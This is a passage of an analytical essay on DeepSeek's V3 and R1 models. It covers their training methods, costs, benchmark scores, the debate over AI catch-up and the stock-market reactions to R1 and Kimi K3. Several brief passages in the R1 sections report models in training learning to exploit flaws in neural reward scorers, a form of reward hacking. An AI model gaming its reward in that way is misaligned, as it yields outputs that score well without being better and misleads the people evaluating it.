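Developers commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplications, which halves the memory those numbers need and in theory doubles the speed of multiplying them.

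Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the developer has to rescale the numbers to fit. If one number in a large table is extreme, rescaling to fit it pushes the rest towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the model, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers, so it moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

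The H800's weakness was slow communication between chips. Its links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second, against the H100's 900. This especially hurts a mixture of experts, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them in almost every layer. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as long communicating as calculating. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that just one of the several legs of this traffic would have taken more than 11 days over the slower network between servers, in a run that lasted about 55 days.

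DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that pairs up pieces of work so that the chip calculates on one while the data for the other is travelling, instead of waiting for it to arrive. DeepSeek also reduced traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. Communication used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, and those 20 did no calculation for the model.

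### The cost, and whether to believe it

DeepSeek counted its costs in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Later training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

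The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is what the run would have cost someone renting the chips at that rate. DeepSeek, however, mostly runs its own data centres.

The published design is enough to estimate the training compute. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and four more to calculate how the parameter should change. For 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token, which includes the operations that relate each token to earlier text, gives 3.7 × 10^24. Both estimates are roughly a third of 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 exceeded.

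Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost, but Epoch AI found this implausible. If DeepSeek did 3.3 × 10^24 operations in the hours it claimed, its chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical 8-bit maximum, which is an ordinary rate. Zhao and colleagues later published the measured speed, 39–44% of the chip's 16-bit maximum. The 8-bit maximum is twice as high, so the measured speed is 20–22% of it, close to Epoch AI's figure.

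Outsiders can check the size of the model but not the number of tokens it was trained on, as Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If DeepSeek trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have cost about twice as much. Amodei still took the reported figure at face value.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The engineers never had to return the final run to an earlier version because of a failure, but they had first tested each technique on smaller models. One of the larger trials, with 21 billion active parameters and 540 billion tokens, would have taken about 2% of V3's compute, so fifty trials of that size would have doubled the cost. V3 also learned from the answers of a reasoning model, an early version of R1,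 and the $10,000 for later training can hardly include the cost of that model.

The $5.6 million also excludes salaries, data collection and the purchase of the chips. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 chips of this generation at roughly $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million.

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put its spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. By these estimates, the servers cost nearly 300 times the $5.6 million reported for V3's training run.

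These figures are rough. Patel and colleagues said they were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* reports their server estimate as $1.3 billion. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which uses some of them for trading. Amodei cited the same count of 50,000 chips, but he attributed the breakdown to SemiAnalysis and warned that the report might not be true, so his agreement adds little evidence. The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek had access to at least $500 million worth of hardware.

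Training costs for American models leave out the same expenses. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic raised billions because it also had to pay for everything else. It is a mistake to compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget, or its $1.6 billion with the cost of one American model.

### How good V3 was

DeepSeek tested V3 against the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

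| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 72.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 59.3 | 51.3 | 64.8 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 |
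| Recent programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 33.4 | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| Long documents (LongBench v2) | 48.1 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on every row except English facts. It lost to Sonnet on science, English facts and software repair, but beat it easily at maths. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and none is held out, so a developer could have tuned its model to many of the questions. Such tuning is less likely for the programming problems, which dated from August to November 2024, and for the long-document test, LongBench v2, which came out only a few weeks before V3. V3 led on both, though its lead over GPT-4o on long documents is too small to mean much.

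The maths scores slightly overstate how good V3's base model is, because V3 was later trained on reasoning-style answers produced with R1's help. When DeepSeek gave an older model, V2.5, the same kind of training, its score on MATH-500 rose from 74.6 to 83.2 and its answers became twice as long. Amodei, whose company makes Claude Sonnet, said that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, which is consistent with the software repair scores.

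The comparison also makes V3 look closer to the frontier than it was. GPT-4o was more than seven months old when V3 came out, and OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that was better at hard problems. V3 was near the frontier for models that answer without long reasoning, and it was strong enough to make Toner, Xiao and Ding's 2023 claim that China was "years, not months" behind out of date.

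### Was V3 "on trend"?

Amodei argued that V3's cost was impressive but predictable. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling to about a quarter of its previous level each year. American labs had trained models like Sonnet up to a year earlier, so an equally good model should now cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, and he guessed that a model of its quality would have needed half the training spending even when Sonnet was trained. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much as the American models and still been "totally normal". He concluded that V3 was on trend at best, and "probably not even that".

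The eightfold figure is slightly too high given his own dates. He described V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older". If costs fall fourfold each year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. With the allowance for quality, V3 should have been about 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper.

Amodei's annual rate was ordinary for the time. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing power per dollar from better chips at about 1.3 times a year. Together these give 3 × 1.3, or 3.9, almost exactly Amodei's figure. But the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, and American labs were already using chips of that generation, so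 the threefold rate, which excludes chip improvements, may be fairer to DeepSeek.

Later estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual pairs of models and gets 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, using a method its own authors call "quite unreliable". The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Its post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the most efficient models of 2023–2025 and finds that matching an existing level of capability took 16 to 60 times less compute each year. One participant in a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong thought this was an overestimate.

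| Annual fall | Source of the rate | Fall over 7–10 months | Expected saving if V3 was worse by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.9–2.5 | 3.8–5.0 |
| 4 times | Amodei | 2.2–3.2 | 4.5–6.3 |
| 10 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 3.8–6.8 | 7.7–14 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 5.0–10 | 10–20 |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 11–30 | 22–61 |

If "a few $10M's" means between $20 million and $50 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper than Sonnet. That is about what would be expected at a rate of three or four times a year, or somewhat better. At ten times a year, V3 looks ordinary or slightly expensive, and at MIRI's rates it looks clearly expensive. However, the MIRI figures are a poor test of V3 because they describe the most efficient models of a period that includes it, so V3 may have helped set the trend it is being judged against.

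The factor of two for quality is the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody has published a formula for converting a few points on a science test into training costs, and V3 was better than Sonnet at some things. Without that factor, Amodei's rate predicts that costs would fall by only 2.2 to 3.2 times, and V3 beat the trend. Epoch AI, which had no model of its own to defend, still tended to support his view. It guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind American labs in software efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, an American lab could have trained V3 for about half the price.

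The comparison depends even more on which American model is chosen. Meta published its training figures, so a comparison with Llama doesn't rely on a competitor's hints. The software developer Willison noted in the blog post *DeepSeek v3* that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3. Meta released it in July 2024, five months before V3, and V3's base model beat Llama's on most of DeepSeek's tests. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, five months should have reduced the GPU-hours needed by less than a factor of two, so V3 was far ahead of the trend when compared with the best open American model. Epoch AI attributes the gap between V3 and Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B to architectural improvements that Llama lacked, and Llama 405B was also a dense model.

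So Amodei was probably right that the leading closed labs could have built something like V3 for a similar sum, though the evidence is mostly his statements about Anthropic's costs. He also had a reason to say so, since he was defending export controls that V3 seemed to discredit. For developers outside those labs, V3 was a large and sudden improvement.

Treating the trend as an explanation has another problem. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One is the move to the transformer, the design that V3 and its rivals all use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the recent gains. In either case, costs fall only for labs that find the particular improvements or learn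 them from somebody else.

### Imitation or engineering

DeepSeek did some of both. Mixtures of experts were several years old, Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and DeepSeek credits earlier research for the idea of predicting several tokens at once. Patel and colleagues say leading American labs had been training in 8 bits for some time. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, reports similar doubts from specialists who felt supercomputer engineers had always done this kind of optimisation.

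But DeepSeek itself developed multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in V2 in May 2024. Patel and colleagues say this took a whole team months. DeepSeek also devised the DualPipe schedule and the method of balancing the experts. Even Amodei, who wanted to play down the significance of the cost, called V3 "the real innovation" and praised its "genuine and impressive innovations" in attention memory and mixtures of experts. Patel and colleagues also believe that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If they are right, imitation accounts for part of V3's quality, but DeepSeek could not have learned how to hide the H800's delays from OpenAI's answers.

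V3 therefore fits neither account of AI competition well. DeepSeek got close to the leaders with a training run that cost several times less, and it worked out much of the know-how for itself. That counts against the lead-based claim about the cost of imitation, and against Aschenbrenner's expectation that China would need stolen algorithms. But DeepSeek also made many discoveries of its own, using a large stock of chips and the experience its engineers had gained on earlier models, whereas a fast follower is supposed to rely on other people's. This reliance on equipment and practice fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, though they might be surprised by how quickly it produced results.

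DeepSeek then published V3's design and weights, and later the code for its 8-bit arithmetic and for moving tokens between chips. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy the improvements "almost immediately", and said that many leading American labs were interested in multi-head latent attention. Amodei thought American companies would reach similar costs without copying, but would use any of DeepSeek's ideas they had not already found. Closed labs rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't easily tell which prediction was right. By publishing V3, DeepSeek had taken the role of the open follower in Kokotajlo's toy model. An American lab with ten times the chips could apply the same savings to a much larger model.

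## DeepSeek-R1: repeating OpenAI's o1 in four months

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model available to the public. OpenAI published no technical account of the model's training and hid the raw chains of thought from users. The policy researcher Ball (2025) writes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that many observers assumed this method was years ahead of anything a foreign competitor had. A little over four months after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and published its weights and a description of its training.

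### Two months, four months or 34 days

In November 2024 DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model called R1-Lite, and Alibaba, a much larger Chinese company, released one called QwQ. OpenAI released the full o1 in December, and R1 followed on 20 January 2025. The lag between OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore depends on which of their releases one compares.

| OpenAI's model | DeepSeek's model | Time between them |
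|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September | R1-Lite preview, November | About two months |
| o1-preview, 12 September | R1, 20 January | 130 days |
| o1, version of 17 December | R1, 20 January | 34 days |

The last row compares the two models with the most similar scores, but DeepSeek took longer than 34 days to build R1, since it had released a preview before OpenAI released the full o1. The best measure of how long it took to reproduce o1 is the 130 days from when rivals could first try a reasoning model to when anyone could download one as good as o1. If R1-Lite was already as good as o1-preview, the lag at that lower level was only two months.

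All three figures leave out the time OpenAI had its models before releasing them. By January it had also announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, so R1 had caught up with a model that OpenAI was about to replace.

Other Western labs also lagged behind OpenAI during those four months. Ball described R1 as the first model to match o1 in public, ahead of anything from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

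### Learning from right and wrong answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The company then used R1-Zero to help build R1, a more polished model. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025.

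DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions in maths, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. For programming problems, the computer ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model earned a second reward for marking clearly where its reasoning ended and its answer began. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. It also avoided using another neural network to score the answers, because a model in training tends to find answers that such a network scores highly but that are no better.

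The training method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek had introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. It works by comparing a model's answers to the same question with one another:

1. The model writes several answers to a question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. Each answer gets an "advantage", A = (r − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
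4. An update to the model's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question asks for the sum of all the multiples of 3 below 20, which is 63, and the model writes four answers. Only one is right, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Leaving aside the reward for layout, the advantages are:

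| Final answer | Mistake | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | None | 1 | (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 |
| 45 | Left out 18 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 84 | Included 21 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 60 | Left out 3 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the whole text of the first answer more likely, including the reasoning that led to 63. If three of the four answers had been right, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A correct answer therefore counts three times as much on a hard question, where only one of the four is right, as on an easier one, where three are. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

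GRPO also limits how far the model can change at once. Let ρ be how many times more likely the updated model is to write a given answer than the version that wrote it. The training maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Once ρ passes 1 + ε, making a good answer even more likely no longer increases its contribution to the average. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, a loose limit that lets a good answer become 11 times as likely before it applies. A small penalty also reduces how far the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

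The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the reward from a half-finished answer. That prediction is difficult when the model may later correct its own mistakes. GRPO doesn't need this network, so it keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three, but it typically needs far more answers per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a trial by Guo and colleagues on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO made the training cheaper and simpler, but another lab could probably have built a similar model without it.

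A strong base model mattered more. V3's base model started with a score of 15.6% on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students. A model with that chance of solving a problem has a 93% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance on each attempt were 1%, that figure would fall to 15%, and the model would learn nothing from most questions. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully, and they started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method began to work well on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

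R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers in total. Its AIME score rose to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work. Answers that included checking were presumably right more often, so the training made them more frequent.

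### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in several stages.

DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand examples. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct reasoning in a more conversational style, then a language model did the same with more of it, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then ran another round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, almost all with answers it had checked, and combined them with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It trained the base model on this collection and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Two other networks scored those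 qualities. DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model learned to exploit their flaws.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Recent programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
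| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The extra stages greatly improved programming and instruction following but barely improved maths, and R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero at science. The written examples initially lowered the AIME score to 59.0, and later stages reversed the drop. Right-or-wrong rewards alone had therefore brought R1-Zero roughly level with o1 in maths and science.

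R1 was about as good as o1 at maths and contest programming, and clearly worse at science, factual questions and editing code. DeepSeek tested its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The AIME 2025 exam is a fairer test, since its questions appeared after R1's training. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for V3. The exam is small, but a model that had only memorised old questions would have done much worse.

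R1 was also far cheaper to use. Ball reported that OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1. Prices depend on how much profit each seller chooses to take, so o1 didn't necessarily cost 27 times as much to run. R1 also had V3's low running costs.

Reasoning makes each question more expensive to answer. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens.

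### What $294,000 paid for

The cost of training R1 was still unknown when Ball wrote in January 2025. Guo and colleagues later put it at $294,000, assuming the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour as for V3.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing the written examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

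DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, or less than 12 days altogether.

The largest cost missing from the $294,000 figure is that of training V3, reported as $5.576 million. Including it brings the total to $5.87 million, of which the reasoning stages account for only 5%. A company without a model like V3 could not have made R1 for $294,000.

Like the figure for V3, the $294,000 leaves out salaries, chips and earlier research. Besides the failed attempts on smaller models, DeepSeek had run preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using a different kind of chip. It had also tried two other methods without success. In one, a network graded each step of the reasoning, but the model could exploit the grading network, which was also expensive to retrain. The other, Monte Carlo tree search, explored possible continuations of an answer,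 as chess and Go programs do with moves, but there were far too many to explore. The paper doesn't give the cost of any of this work.

o1's cost is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. This would make R1 ten times cheaper in training compute. But the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added comparatively little. It is therefore mostly a guess about GPT-4o, just as most of the R1 figure is V3. The tenfold difference says something about the two base models and almost nothing about which company was more efficient at teaching a model to reason.

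### What had spilled over

OpenAI had published neither its method nor o1's raw reasoning, but DeepSeek knew that reinforcement learning could make a language model much better at reasoning, and it had o1's scores to aim for. People still dispute whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs.

That knowledge may have helped a lot. In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and other runners soon did the same. Epoch AI thinks AI has similar "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too, so they try seriously. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information.

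The other explanation is that DeepSeek was already on its way to inventing reasoning models independently. It had been using reinforcement learning to improve a maths model since at least February 2024. Its unsuccessful attempts at step-by-step grading and tree search also suggest that it was still looking for a method, since it would have had little reason to try them if it had obtained OpenAI's. Ball wrote that "discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized", and thought the method was simple enough that it was unsurprising for a team of DeepSeek's quality to find something similar.

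At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024. Because o1 was not yet public, the model could not have learned from its answers. Its AIME 2024 score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version of the model. That is far below R1's score, but it shows that the method can improve reasoning without help from o1.

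The experiment would be even more significant if DeepSeek ran it before September 2024, because DeepSeek would then have had the central idea before OpenAI revealed it. The paper's wording could mean that the experiment came before o1, or only that Alibaba's model did.

The order of events favours the four-minute-mile explanation. No company had released a reasoning model before o1-preview, and two Chinese companies did so within three months of it. If they had all been working independently, it would be quite a coincidence for the other releases to come so soon after OpenAI's. However, base models at several labs may have become good enough to build reasoning models on at about the same time. DeepSeek's failures with small models make this plausible.

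The most likely explanation combines the two. DeepSeek already had the training method and people who knew how to use it, and o1's success gave the company a good reason to devote more chips to that line of research than to others. Dated records of its experiments could show whether this is right.

In either case, OpenAI's secrecy gave it a few months' lead. The much tighter security that Aschenbrenner wanted for labs' algorithms would not have helped much here, because a competent rival needed so little information. Gwern had been right that Chinese researchers were good at following once somebody had set a clear target, though he had expected catching up to take years.

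Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying can usually make up for a large shortage of chips. A follower has to work out which ideas matter and then start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. R1 avoided most of that delay because its reasoning stages took less than 12 days of computing, on top of a base model that DeepSeek was going to build anyway. A breakthrough that required a new, larger base model would take longer to copy.

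Once DeepSeek had published its paper, American labs could learn from it too. Amodei called R1 "much less interesting" than V3 and said that it "essentially replicates" o1. A reader who commented on a LessWrong copy of his essay, *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, wondered whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, and cited the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test, which considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". Outsiders can't tell whether the big American labs learned anything from R1-Zero, because those labs may already have known that a model could learn to reason without written examples.

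It was news to many other people. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that researchers were using R1's methods to improve existing models and trying to extend them beyond maths and programming. The richest labs could also use these methods, as they could V3's savings. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

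### Amodei's "crossover point"

Amodei argued that R1 had been so easy to make because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Companies had spent years scaling up the training of base models, but all of them were still spending very little on this newer method. At that stage, he wrote, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains". Any company with a strong base model could therefore catch up cheaply at what he called a "crossover point". He predicted that this "will rapidly cease to be true", because companies were already working to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

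He guessed that R1 had been very cheap to make once DeepSeek had V3, and the $294,000 figure published months later supports his guess. Ball likewise thought that reasoning models needed little compute only in the early stages, and noted that OpenAI's researchers had compared o1 to GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019. Ball was also defending export controls, and the argument helped both men because it implied that R1 was a poor guide to the future.

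Simple arithmetic shows why scale could matter. At $2 per GPU-hour, $300 million buys 150 million GPU-hours. The 512 chips that trained R1 would need 33 years to do that much work. Even the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek would need 125 days, with none left for research or serving customers.

A computer can check a maths answer almost instantly, but testing a change to a large program takes much longer. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 scored only 49.2 on software repair, against V3's 42.0. Training models for longer and more realistic work should take more computing power, which would help the companies with the most chips.

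Running the models could become an obstacle too. RAND noted that reasoning models improve with more computing power both during training and when answering questions. A follower that could train such a model might still lack the chips to offer it to millions of people.

Continued imitation would count against Amodei's prediction only if the leading labs raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders need to check that first. If they did, he would be right if fewer companies could produce frontier reasoning models and the followers' lag grew well beyond R1's four months, especially on held-out tests. It would also support him if the few followers that kept up had to spend almost as much as the leaders. He would be wrong if Chinese labs went on matching new American models within about four months while spending a small fraction as much.

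Distillation complicates the test, because a follower that trained on the leader's answers might keep up without paying for much reinforcement learning of its own. Matching the leader would then still be cheap, contrary to Amodei's prediction, but it would depend on the leader continuing to sell access to its best models. Amodei gave no date, but "rapidly" is hard to reconcile with a wait of many years, so it is reasonable to look for the effect in models released in 2026.

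## The January 2025 market fall and the first expert verdicts

Share prices show roughly what investors expect companies to earn. On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy compared this fall with the one in July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model. Both models were close to the frontier, and the American stock market fell by about the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most.

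### Two falls of the same size

Taboga measured each fall between the closing prices on the first and last days of a chosen period. The first period, from Friday 24 to Monday 27 January 2025, covers one day of trading. The second, from 15 to 17 July 2026, covers two trading days, the first of which was the day of Kimi K3's release.

| | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
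| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |

In January 2025 investors reacted to R1's cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, and R1's reported training costs were very low. If anyone could build and run a frontier model so cheaply, the world would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed, which would hurt Nvidia much more than its customers. Shares in Amazon and Meta, which were spending billions on AI data centres, rose slightly.

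Kimi K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used a lot of tokens to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Investors therefore learned little from K3 about how many chips AI would need, though they did learn that one more company could sell a model near the frontier.

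That was worst for companies that sold similar models and had little else to sell. GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax had the only open model that could take in images and video. Alibaba and Tencent publish open-weight models too, but Taboga points out that they can also make money from AI through their large businesses, whoever builds the best model. Alphabet and Meta, which develop their own models, fell further than Nvidia in July 2026. This fits the same explanation, although they lost far less than Zhipu.

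Other news complicates the comparison. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares generally and reacting to renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these causes. He warns that other news may just as easily have hidden part of a model's effect as exaggerated it, so the figures can't be read as upper limits on that effect.

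The differences between companies are better evidence than the size of the falls, because a war in the Middle East is unlikely to affect Zhipu alone. But the table has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax. R1 was a free model that competed directly with theirs, so it might have hurt them too. The evidence that R1 frightened chip investors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did not hurt Chinese rivals.

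The timing also makes it hard to treat the January prices as a considered forecast. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost on 26 December, a month before the fall, and R1 had been available for a week. Taboga attributes the delay to the time download figures and outside analyses took to circulate. Froman (2025) noted in *DeepSeek* that prices had partly recovered by the end of the week.

### What became of the demand for chips

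Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. AI use also grew sharply over roughly the same period. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week in July 2026, about 110 times as many. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes people consume more of it. Moonshot ran so short of computing power that it had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3.

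Investors had been too pessimistic about chips, but perhaps not by much. A one-in-three chance that Nvidia would lose half its value would justify a fall of about 17%, so investors could have marked the shares down that far and still thought continued growth more likely. One good year can't show that those odds were wrong. Nvidia's growth also doesn't prove that cheap models caused the extra demand, since American companies might have bought just as many chips if R1 had never existed.

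The market fell in January because investors feared that better methods would replace chips, but over the next 18 months developers used both. This supports the lead-based view that computing power is a valuable asset. It is weaker evidence on whether the companies with the most chips will stay ahead.

The OpenRouter figures also bear on whether AI companies can keep their customers. Taboga cites a study that found closed models handled about 80% of the marketplace's tokens between May and September 2025, even though they cost around six times as much as open ones. Customers seemed to be paying for reliability or to avoid switching. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs had only 23% of the traffic, down from 64% when R1 came out, although their total use had grown almost fortyfold. The 80% and 23% figures count different sets of models. OpenRouter also makes switching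 unusually easy, so its figures probably understate customer loyalty elsewhere. But the advantage of arriving first had clearly weakened on OpenRouter.

### Security scholars

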